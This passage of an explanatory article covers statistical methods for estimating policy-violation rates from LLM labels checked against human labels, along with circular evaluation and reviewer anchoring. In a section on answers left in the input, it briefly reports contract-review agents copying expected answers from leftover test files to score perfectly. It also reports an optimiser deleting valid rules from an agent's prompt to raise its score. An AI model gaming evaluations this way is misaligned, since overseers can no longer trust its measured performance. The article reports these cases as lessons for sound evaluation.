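The team has to estimate *f* from harmless items with gold labels. A random sample of 1,000 items contains about 995 harmless ones, so the estimate of *f* has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.44 points. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Counting the violations among the 1,000 gold labels gives a standard error of 0.22 points. To match that with the correction, the platform would have to measure *f* on more than 5,000 harmless items.

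An existing gold set could supply those items, but if its borderline cases make *f* higher than in production, the corrected rate will be too low or even negative. Errors can also depend on how popular an item is. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate *r* and *f* from the part of Pinterest's daily sample that also goes to human reviewers, using the same sampling weights as for prevalence.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected silver rate. It applies the correction when *f* is at least about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change in prevalence the team needs to detect. When *f* is much smaller, the correction has little bias to remove and mostly adds uncertainty.

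In the invented tier, *f* is 82% of the measured rate, so the rule clearly requires a correction. To avoid one, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, which would produce five false alarms in the tier and cancel the five misses. The correction is least precise where it is most needed, so a team in that position may do better to improve the prompt first.

A change in *f* can also look like a change in violations. If an update to the invented model raised *f* from 2% to 2.5%, the silver rate would rise to 2.94%. A team that still corrected with the old value would report that violations had doubled. For this reason, Pinterest checks sudden rises by labeling the same items again and sending experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate. If the model caused the rise, the team measures *r* and *f* again and revises its estimates for the affected days.

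### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't require the team to estimate recall and the false positive rate separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average silver label in a large pool of *N* items. They then take a random sample of *n* items with gold labels, calculate the average difference between gold and silver, and add it to the silver average:

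estimate = average silver label in the pool + average of (gold − silver) in the gold sample.

Each label counts as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In the invented tier, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain on average 5 violations and 24.4 flags, so the average difference, gold minus silver, would be −1.94 percentage points. Adding this to the 2.44% flag rate gives a violation rate of 0.5%.

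The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it has no systematic error, however poor the silver labels are. Because the gold sample is random, its silver rate is the same as the pool's on average, so the two cancel on average and leave the gold rate. If a broken model flagged every item, the silver rate would be 100%. Adding the average difference would subtract the share of harmless items in the gold sample, so the estimate would equal the gold rate.

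The cancellation fails if the gold items are not a random sample. If half the platform's gold items were violations, as they might be in a set built for testing, the same error rates would give an average difference of 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.02, or +4 points, and a "corrected" rate of 6.44%. A team can give some items a higher chance of selection than others, but it has to know every item's chance and weight the results accordingly. The gold items must also have played no part in tuning the prompt, or the correction will be too small.

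Survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages, under the name difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For an average, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(gold − silver) / *n* + Var(silver) / *N*),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs from item to item.

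### How silver labels can make an estimate worse

If the silver pool is very large, the second term in this formula is close to zero, and the precision depends on how much the difference between gold and silver labels varies. In the invented tier, the difference is +1 for the 0.05% of items that the model misses, −1 for the 1.99% that it wrongly flags, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.0204 − 0.0194² = 0.0200. The gold labels have a variance of only 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.0050, because almost all of them are "harmless".

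Adding the silver labels therefore makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 gold labels, prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.22 from the gold labels alone. Prediction-powered inference would need about 4,000 gold labels to match the precision of 1,000 gold labels alone. False alarms outnumber real violations by four to one, so random variation in the number of false alarms in the gold sample adds more noise than variation in the number of violations.

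Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the silver labels a weight λ:

estimate = gold average + λ × (silver average in the pool − silver average in the gold sample).

If the gold sample has fewer flags than the pool, it probably also has too few violations, so the formula raises the estimate. Setting λ = 0 ignores the silver labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

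With a very large pool, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(gold) − 2λ Cov(gold, silver) + λ² Var(silver)) / *n*,

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two labels vary together. This is smallest when λ = Cov(gold, silver) / Var(silver). In the invented tier, that is 0.00438 / 0.0238, or about 0.18. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ has a simple meaning: it is the share of violations among flagged items (18.4%) minus the share among unflagged items (0.05%). A missing flag in the gold sample thus counts as a little under a fifth of a missing violation.

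With the best λ, the variance becomes Var(gold) × (1 − ρ²) / *n*, where ρ is the correlation between gold and silver labels. In the invented tier ρ² is 0.16, so about 840 gold labels combined with silver labels give the same variance as 1,000 gold labels alone. A labeller that is 98% accurate therefore reduces the number of gold labels needed by at most 16% if the team chooses the gold items purely at random. With the same recall and false positive rate, the reduction could be up to 42% if 2% of the items were violations, and 78% if half were.

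| Method, with 1,000 random gold labels | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Silver rate without correction | 2.44% | close to 0 |
| Gold labels alone | 0.5% | 0.22 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with *r* and *f* from the gold sample | about 0.5% | 0.51 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.5% | 0.20 points |

The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than gold labels alone holds only for large samples. The team has to estimate λ from its gold labels, and 1,000 labels with about five violations give little information about it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used this method to compare translation systems and found in simulations that the usual significance test could raise too many false alarms when there were few gold labels. It also cites a warning that intervals can be too narrow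 if a team uses the same gold labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval.

### How many gold labels a study needs

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), the language model labels every item and people label a sample. Kim combines the two with a doubly robust estimator. For an average, it is

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ [*ŷ*ⱼ + (δⱼ / πⱼ)(*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ)],

where *ŷ*ⱼ is the gold label predicted from the silver one and *y*ⱼ is the actual gold label. δⱼ is 1 if the item has a gold label and 0 if not, and πⱼ is the item's chance of getting one. Dividing by πⱼ corrects for the selection, as in Pinterest's prevalence estimate.

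The name "doubly robust" comes from research on missing data and means that the estimator works if either the predictions or the assumed chances of observing each item are right. In many studies, nobody knows why some data are missing, so both could be wrong. Here the team sets each item's chance of getting a gold label, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor.

Kim then calculates how many gold labels a study needs. Let *n*\* be the number it would need without a language model, and let *R*² be an estimate of the squared correlation between the gold labels and the predictions. If every item has the same chance π = *n* / *N* of getting a gold label, the two designs are equally precise when

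1 / *n*\* = (1 / *N*) × [1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 − *R*²)].

Solving for the number of gold labels gives

*n* = *n*\*(1 − *R*²) / (1 − *n*\**R*² / *N*).

Suppose a study needs 200 gold labels without a model and *R*² is 0.7. With 2,000 silver labels, it needs 60 / 0.93 gold labels, which rounds up to 65. With 400 silver labels, it needs 93. Adding more silver labels brings the number of gold labels needed closer to *n*\*(1 − *R*²), here 60, but never below it.

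The quality of the silver labels therefore limits how much adding more of them can help. Suppose a study needs 100 gold labels without a model. Doubling the silver labels from 200 to 400 reduces the gold labels it needs from 33 to 25 if *R*² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if *R*² is 0.1. On the invented platform, 10,000 silver labels would reduce the number of gold labels needed from 1,000 to about 850.

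The team needs a value for *R*² before the study starts. If a small or unrepresentative pilot leads the team to overestimate it, they will collect too few gold labels and get a less precise result than planned. Kim suggests using a deliberately low value. Even this is difficult when violations are rare, because a small pilot may contain none.

### More gold labels where the model is weak

A gold label adds less information where the model already predicts it well. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, one with an *R*² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. To match the precision of 200 gold labels used without a model, the most efficient design has people label 33 items in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. A design that concentrates on the first group, with 150 labels there and 45 in the second, needs 195 for the same precision.

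Sampling both groups at the same rate would require about 101 labels by the same formula, so the best split saves only seven. In the cases Kim calculated, the best split saved at most 12.9% compared with an equal rate, when *R*² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. The saving was barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

These examples assume that gold labels vary equally among flagged and unflagged items. When violations are rare, the labels vary far more among flagged items, and the gain can be much larger. Suppose the invented platform's experts label all 244 flagged items in the high-traffic tier and a random 756 of the rest. They find all 45 violations among the flagged items, so only the number of missed violations remains uncertain. The standard error falls to about 0.08 points, compared with 0.20 for PPI++ with 1,000 random gold labels. The 16% limit therefore applies to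 a purely random gold sample, and the same silver labels can save far more when they also determine which items people check.

This design can make the estimate look more precise than it is. About two-thirds of the time, the 756 unflagged items would contain no violations, and the estimate would be 0.45%. A standard formula would then give a confidence interval of zero width, even though the experts could only be 95% confident that the model had missed fewer than about 40 violations, which would put the true rate below roughly 0.85%.

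A team can also use the model's confidence to choose which items people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024), the language model labels each text and gives a probability that its label is right. As human labels come in, a second model is trained to predict the language model's error from that probability. Each text's chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error. The final estimate corrects for these unequal chances and, like PPI++, includes a tuned weight.

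Gligorić and colleagues tested this on politeness in online requests, views on global warming and political bias in the media. It reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each case. The model's stated confidence matched its accuracy fairly well in these tests, which is not true of every model and task. Poor confidence scores wouldn't bias the estimate, but they could make it less precise, because a few confidently mislabelled texts could dominate it, as low-scoring items did in Pinterest's simulation.

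### Limits on the savings

The most-cited limit on how much silver labels can reduce the need for gold labels applies to a slightly different task, estimating one model's accuracy with another model as the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. This holds however many silver labels the judge produces, as long as each answer is either right or wrong and the gold items are a random sample. A slightly weaker limit holds when the judge gives graded scores.

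In a yes-or-no task, when the judge and the evaluated model disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, it is wrong in at least half of the disagreements. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the model has made a mistake, and ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

This can happen even when the judge is a much larger model. In the remainder of the invented platform, the small classifier is 98.6% accurate, while the language model would be 97.8% accurate because it raises more false alarms. Using the language model to estimate the classifier's accuracy would reduce the number of gold labels needed by about 36% if the two made independent errors, and by less if the classifier had learned the language model's mistakes.

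In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Savings can exceed the one-half limit when the judge is clearly better than the evaluated model, or when a team uses silver labels to choose which items get gold labels.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to save more by no longer requiring the estimate to be strictly unbiased. Their method finds the values of *r*, *f* and the true rate that best explain the gold and silver labels together, while restricting *r* and *f* to a plausible range calculated from the gold labels. This prevents the estimate from relying on error rates that the gold labels make unlikely, but it introduces a small bias if the true values of *r* and *f* lie outside the range.

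If the error rates were known exactly, each silver label would be worth ρ² gold labels, according to Shen and colleagues, so 10,000 silver labels from the invented tier would be worth about 1,600 gold ones. But with 1,000 gold labels and 10,000 silver ones, assuming an *f* half a point too low would shift the estimate by about 0.35 points, more than the standard error from gold labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction is fragile in the same way.

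On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was up to about 9% lower than that of methods such as PPI++. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few gold labels. With many gold labels, the other methods also become precise, while any bias from wrong limits on *r* and *f* remains in this method's estimates.

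### Which labeller saves the most gold labels

A team that wants silver labels to reduce human work should choose the labeller by its squared correlation with the gold labels, not by its accuracy. Gao and colleagues turn this into a measure for comparing automatic scores of translation quality. For each pair of translation systems, they calculate the difference in human score and the difference in automatic score on every text, then square the correlation between the two differences. The average over all pairs estimates the share of human labels that the automatic score saves, so a value of 0.4 means that a study needs about 40% fewer human labels.

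The paper tests the approach on six datasets from annual translation competitions, each with 25 to 35 automatic scores. Its measure ranks these scores quite differently from existing measures of how well an automatic score ranks translation systems. Without human labels, 95% confidence intervals from the language-model score GEMBA contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the estimates with human labels raised this to about 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

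The next table applies the squared correlation to several invented labellers in the high-traffic tier.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Gold labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| The invented language model | 90% | 2% | 98.0% | 16% |
| Finds every violation | 100% | 2% | 98.0% | 20% |
| Cautious | 60% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 45% |
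| Few false alarms, high recall | 90% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 74% |

Finding every violation would raise the saving by only four points, while reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise it by 58. The cautious labeller misses 40% of violations, so it would be a poor way to decide what to remove. But it is much better than the invented language model for estimating the number of violations. A platform may reasonably use different prompts for the two purposes.

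### Wrong conclusions from silver labels

Silver labels can also create false differences between groups, as in the refugee interviews. Suppose 0.5% of posts in each of two languages break a policy, but the model's false positive rate is 2% in one language and 3% in the other. The silver rates would be 2.4% and 3.4%. With 10,000 posts in each language, this difference would be highly significant in a standard test, and more silver labels would make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

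In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often silver labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

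About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the most capable models and 50% with the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding one that didn't exist. Even when a model's labels led to correctly detecting an effect, the estimated size of that effect was off by 40% to 77% on average. The share of wrong conclusions varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology.

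Part of this error rate comes from treating statistical significance as yes or no. If human labels give a *p*-value (the measure that decides significance) of 0.04 and silver labels give 0.06, the two fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, and the conclusion counts as wrong although the evidence is almost the same. Close to that threshold, nearly 70% of conclusions were wrong. Borderline cases do not explain all the errors, since the errors in effect size were also large. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate models generally led to fewer wrong conclusions.

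Common checks predicted this risk poorly. The risk did not correlate with how well human annotators agreed on a task. Prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the variation the researchers could explain, and the model's accuracy accounted for 8%.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of choosing human labels and correcting the results, including Gligorić and colleagues' method. With just 100 human labels and no silver ones, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real effect appeared significant. With methods that added over 100,000 silver labels, that share ranged from 10% to 40%, excluding methods that missed 80% or more of the real effects. Statistical corrections reduced false findings but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, the best approaches reduced the overall share of wrong conclusions to about 20%.

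These results are consistent with the theory behind the corrections. Uncorrected silver labels give very narrow confidence intervals because the formula treats every label as correct. An interval that accounts for labeling errors is wider, so a study that depends on a few hundred gold labels will miss small effects with or without silver labels. The advantage of 100 human labels is limited to avoiding false findings, since such a small sample would miss many real effects. A researcher who mainly fears reporting a false finding has good reason to rely on human labels, while one screening for possible effects may accept more false findings.

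The same freedom to choose models and prompts makes deliberate manipulation easy. A researcher who picked among the 18 models and a handful of reworded prompts could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and hidden 98% of the real effects. Some combination of model and prompt reversed the direction of the difference in 68% of the cases where a real one existed. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

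## When silver labels are used to check themselves

All these corrections depend on gold labels that people assigned independently of the model. A team with few gold labels may be tempted to test its systems on silver labels, which are plentiful. If a system makes the same errors as the silver labels, the test counts those errors as correct. Researchers call this circular evaluation.

Suppose the invented platform tests classifiers on the language model's labels for its 10,000 high-traffic items. When a silver label is right, a classifier is scored the same as it would be on the gold label. Its accuracy on silver labels can therefore differ from its accuracy on gold labels by at most the silver error rate, which is 204 in 10,000 (2.04%). That is four times the share of violations in the tier.

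| Classifier | Accuracy on silver | Accuracy on gold | Kappa with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the language model exactly | 100% | 98.0% | 0.30 |
| Always right | 98.0% | 100% | 1 |
| Never flags anything | 97.6% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Same error rates as the language model, but independent errors | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.30 |

When scored against the silver labels, the copy scores higher than a classifier that never makes a mistake. The perfect classifier would also appear to find only 18% of violations, because it correctly clears 199 of the 244 items that the model flagged.

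*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) similarly argues that no search engine can score higher than the labeller whose judgements serve as the answer key. Human labels impose the same limit, since a search engine that corrects an assessor's mistake loses points for it. But developers build search engines from the same language models that might write the labels, which makes shared errors much more likely.

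*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 60 search systems from a 2024 competition. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a tool that grades search results with a language model, had both judged the systems' results. The two sets of labels ranked about 8% of system pairs in opposite orders. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and compared the systems again. The share of pairs ranked in opposite orders rose to 18%, and to about 28% among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones.

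Re-sorting improved the results when judged by the human labels, so the silver labels were useful for building better systems. They were misleading only when used to test systems built with them. The experiment is an extreme case because it used the same grades to re-sort the results and to score them. In the original competition, one system that included a language-model evaluator scored 0.81 on UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 on the human ones.

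### Silver labels promoted to gold

An evaluation can become circular when a team uses a model's labels as the reference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* avoided the benchmark RewardBench 2 because some of its reference labels came from language models, including cases where GPT-4o and Claude agreed. GPT-4o and a Claude model were both among the study's nine judges.

One test in Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a language model to rate the code in 54 directories on a five-point scale. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. A second model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this is an example of the arrangement the paper argues against, and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

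The disclosure lets readers reinterpret the results. A prompt that Wahi tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of their human scores, but only 51.9% of the scores across all 54 directories. If the engineers had scored those same 15, the prompt matched 12 of their scores and 16 (41%) of the model's labels for the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to tuning on too small a set. But the model's labels may also be wrong, and telling the two explanations apart would require human scores for those 39 directories.

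Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score was the paper's most successful change, raising the number of matches from 23 to 28. Since most of the reference scores came from a model, some of this gain may be closer agreement with that model. Elsewhere the paper still describes all 54 directories as labelled by experts.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different model for the test helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Dietz and colleagues warn that models tend to prefer text from their own family, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. More accurate models also share more errors, so a more accurate judge may be less independent.

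*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judged which of two answers was better and was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for effective votes, together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

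Some of these shared errors, where three accurate models all contradict the reference label, may be mistakes in the label. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and the three models' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation between ten weaker judges (five small models, each with two kinds of prompt). But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so their own errors far outnumbered the added ones.

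Errors were much more independent between a leading model and a small open-weight one, with an average correlation of 0.07. But combining the two kinds of model didn't always make the vote more accurate. A mix of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Models with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

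On the graded questions, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Most of the judges gave lower marks than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that unwritten rating habits like this could produce the pattern. Even so, using one of these models to check another would mislead a team that wanted to reproduce the human ratings.

### Answers left in the input

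A model can also score well because its input contains the answer. Some of Wahi's contract-review agents could open files left over from earlier tests. They found the expected answers there and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68%.

Wahi discovered this because the agents had "passed" a case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now deliberately includes such impossible cases and investigates any perfect score.

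Meta guards against a less obvious version of the problem in its system for classifying internal data. A field may already have a privacy label, perhaps from an older system. If the classifier received that label as input, it could repeat it and appear accurate without using any other evidence. Meta's software therefore hides such labels from the model. It also excludes them from the fixed rules that the software learns from past decisions, since a rule could copy the old label too.

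### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Teams often try to turn silver labels into gold by having people review them. This can make the evaluation circular if reviewers tend to accept the labels they are shown, which is known as anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York with themes from a list of 20. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked without AI suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

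The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. Highlighting the suggestions also raised the share on which all five people agreed from 8% to 38%. Workers with suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, although they also had an extra question to answer. The control group found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while people who saw the suggestions as plain text found it in 19.

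GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, the same comparison gave 0.44 and 0.79. Better labels could explain part of the rise, because suggestions may remind people of themes they would have missed. But the F1 between the two models' labels was only 0.62, even though each model scored well against labels from people who had seen its own suggestions. This suggests that much of the rise came from people anchoring on the suggestions.

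The task was subjective, and crowd workers may be easier to influence than experts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they reported. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

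Experts may be less likely to rely too much on a model's labels. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did so too, and found a much weaker effect. In a small check for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made labelling take about 50% longer, which is a reason teams show the labels. The check involved two people and 40 texts, so it is weak evidence about anchoring.

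Anchoring can also be hidden when the reference shares the model's errors. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI assistant trained on labels from a public repository. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant's help, as measured against labels from the same repository.

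A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels or the assistant's answers. They considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to answer yes or no. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The panel also found arthritis in five knees that the repository had labelled healthy. If the assistant had learned to call such a knee healthy, students gained a point for accepting its mistake and lost one for correcting it.

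The panel's grades could also be wrong. Before discussion, its three members agreed on yes-or-no grades with a kappa of only 0.38. The smaller gain may also partly reflect the smaller set of images. The study's firmer result is that the assistant's apparent benefit depended on whose grades were treated as correct.

Suppose experts on the invented platform check the model's 244 high-traffic flags with the word "violation" already on the screen, and accept 30% of the false alarms. They would confirm about 60 harmless items along with the 45 real violations, so the model's precision would appear to be 43% instead of 18%. Beck and colleagues warn that adding reviewers who saw the same suggestion might raise agreement without improving the labels.

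Teams can avoid this by having people label the items before they see the model's answer. When that takes too long, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong labels among those under review. If reviewers miss many of the planted errors, they have probably missed many real ones too.

### Meta's separate loops and judge panel

Meta's engineers ran into circular evaluation while tuning their classifier. One series of changes seemed to improve it when they used the same model's earlier labels as the reference. When they used a frozen set of human-reviewed labels instead, they found that the changes had moved the classifier away from the policy's intent.

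Meta therefore separates two processes. In the reference loop, people decide uncertain or high-risk cases, and their labels go into an append-only set, which engineers can add to but can't overwrite. If a label changes, the old version and its source stay on record. A model's label never enters the set automatically. In the optimisation loop, the prompts, rules and evidence can change quickly, but each change is measured against the reference set to see whether it is an improvement. This protection would be weaker if the reviewers saw the model's recommendation before deciding, and Meta doesn't say whether they do.

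For routine quality control, Meta uses a panel of three judges, which are the same model with different prompts. The model is larger than the classifier and deliberately different from it. Meta instructs the first judge to label directly, the second to critique the evidence before labeling, and the third to use only metadata, such as which team owns the data and where it came from, and to ignore names and descriptions. Meta then takes the majority label and compares it with the human labels using kappa.

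If the three prompts produce different labels, the label may depend on the prompt's wording. The metadata prompt can reveal more because it changes the evidence as well as the wording. If the other two prompts lead the model to label a field called "age" as personal data only because of its name, the metadata prompt may not.

The panel can't reveal an error that the judge model makes with all three prompts. All three votes can be wrong in the same way if the model misinterprets a policy term or an internal abbreviation, or if the input lacks relevant evidence.

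Research on other panels suggests that rewording the prompt doesn't reliably remove shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt for all nine models or reversing the order of the answers left them worth about two independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if their errors had been independent. Among Hossain and colleagues' ten weaker judges, the two versions of a model shared fewer errors than different models did on one dataset, but more on another.

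Meta's test of removing one field at a time can miss errors in a similar way, because if two fields repeat the same wrong information, the label stays the same whichever one is removed. To find errors that both checks miss, people would have to label a random sample of the cases that look safe, without seeing the model's answer.

Meta also has rules for when to stop tuning. If the kappa scores suggest that some labels are wrong, the software expands the audit. If quality falls for two or more rounds, it freezes all changes. If the labels or categories seem broken, it stops and hands the problem to a person. It also ends runs that alternate between two prompts without improving.

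These rules can't catch a wrong reference label if matching it raises the score. In one of Wahi's legal tasks, a software error had labelled an agreement compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the test counted this as a false alarm. The automated optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved its score. People have to recheck the reference labels to find such errors, especially when tuning removes a rule that used to work.

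### Pinterest's two drift checks

Even a sound test goes out of date when the content, the policy or the labelling model changes, which is known as drift. A falling score doesn't show which of these has changed. Tian and colleagues describe two checks that Pinterest uses to tell changes in content from changes in the system.

To detect changed content, the company tests its language model on the newest items in each release of the golden set. If the model does clearly worse on them than on older items, people may be posting kinds of content that the prompt doesn't cover. To detect a changed system, the company periodically reruns the same model and prompt on the version of the golden set used in the original test. Because the items and labels haven't changed, a significant change in the score points to a technical cause, such as a software bug or an altered component. Repeating the test also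 helps with models from outside companies, which can be updated or withdrawn without notice, as Dietz and colleagues note.

The check on new items is harder to interpret. Pinterest chooses new gold items partly because they differ from existing ones, so the model might do worse on them even if production content hadn't changed. The new batch may also be small. If it contains 50 violations and the model finds 45, the model's estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A random sample of recent production items would give a better estimate of how much content has changed, although it would contain few violations.

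Neither check is designed to detect a change in how the experts interpret the policy. If they gradually became stricter without a formal revision, the model would score worse on new items and the same on old ones, as if the content had changed. Having the experts relabel some old items without seeing the earlier labels would help to distinguish a change in interpretation from a change in content. A formal policy change is easier to handle because Pinterest relabels the golden set.

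### The proposed Gold-Certified Set

Pinterest's golden set is too small for some uses, such as large-scale tests of small classifiers. Tian and colleagues propose a much larger "Gold-Certified Set" as future work, with labels from cheaper sources calibrated against the golden set. These labels would be less trustworthy than those in the golden set.

Certification could establish how often a labeller makes each kind of error on items like those in the golden set, under a particular version of the policy. This would be enough to reject poor labellers, and users could estimate how many wrong labels to expect. Certification could not show that any individual label is right, so the labels would still be silver.

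When violations are rare, even a good result on gold labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a labeller raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless gold items. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the hypothetical high-traffic tier, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms alongside 50 real violations. The tier's rate would probably be lower if the gold items were mostly borderline.

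Certification also can't prevent circular evaluation, because it measures the language model's errors but not how many of them a classifier shares. Suppose the platform certified its language model and knew from gold labels that its recall was exactly 90% and its false positive rate exactly 2%. An exact copy of the model and a classifier with the same error rates but independent errors would be equally accurate on the gold labels. On the certified labels, the copy would score 100% and the other classifier 96%.

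A classifier trained on the certified labeller's labels is especially likely to repeat that labeller's mistakes. The team can test for this by also scoring each classifier against the gold labels. If a classifier scores higher than the others on the certified labels but not on the gold labels, it has probably learned the labeller's mistakes.

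## Whether a silver label may settle a high-stakes case

Although certification can't show which of a language model's labels are wrong, an organisation may still want to act on individual silver labels, for example by removing a post or deciding which patient gets a call. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The model makes no more errors than the people who would otherwise decide.
2. Its errors do not fall mainly on one group.
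3. People can find its errors and reverse them.
4. The law allows it.

If all four hold, a human decision takes time and money without protecting anyone better. Whether they hold depends on the decision being made, which is partly why organisations differ on which cases a silver label may settle.

### Where organisations draw the line

Pinterest's measurement team uses its silver labels only for totals and never to act against content or users. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts check the model's false alarms, they typically find borderline material close to the policy line. A prevalence figure that includes some of this material still tracks how unpleasant the site is for users. But if a false alarm led to a removal, a user would lose a permitted post, however close it was to the line. Keeping the labels out of enforcement also protects the measurement. If the same labels decided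 removals, violations the model missed would stay on the platform and be left out of the prevalence figure.

Kim keeps expert ratings as the standard in areas such as mental-health safety, where undetected errors have serious consequences, and treats a model's ratings as supporting data. One reason is that agreement between experts and models varies widely within a single task. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Kim's statistical method corrects an average, but it can't show whether the model was right about a conversation that no expert has read.

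Meta requires human approval for rules that could change how it protects sensitive data, but an approved rule classifies data without further review. Approving rules instead of individual labels works best when many items follow the same pattern, as data fields often do. The correct label for a post depends more on context, so a rule's approval is weaker evidence that it will classify each post correctly.

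The model that Thomas and colleagues tested at Google would also settle individual cases. If it cleared someone's report as harmless, no human would review that report, even if the threat was real. The researchers considered full automation but thought it more suitable to divide the work between the model and human reviewers, because the model matched human verdicts only 90% to 98% of the time.

### The case for automation

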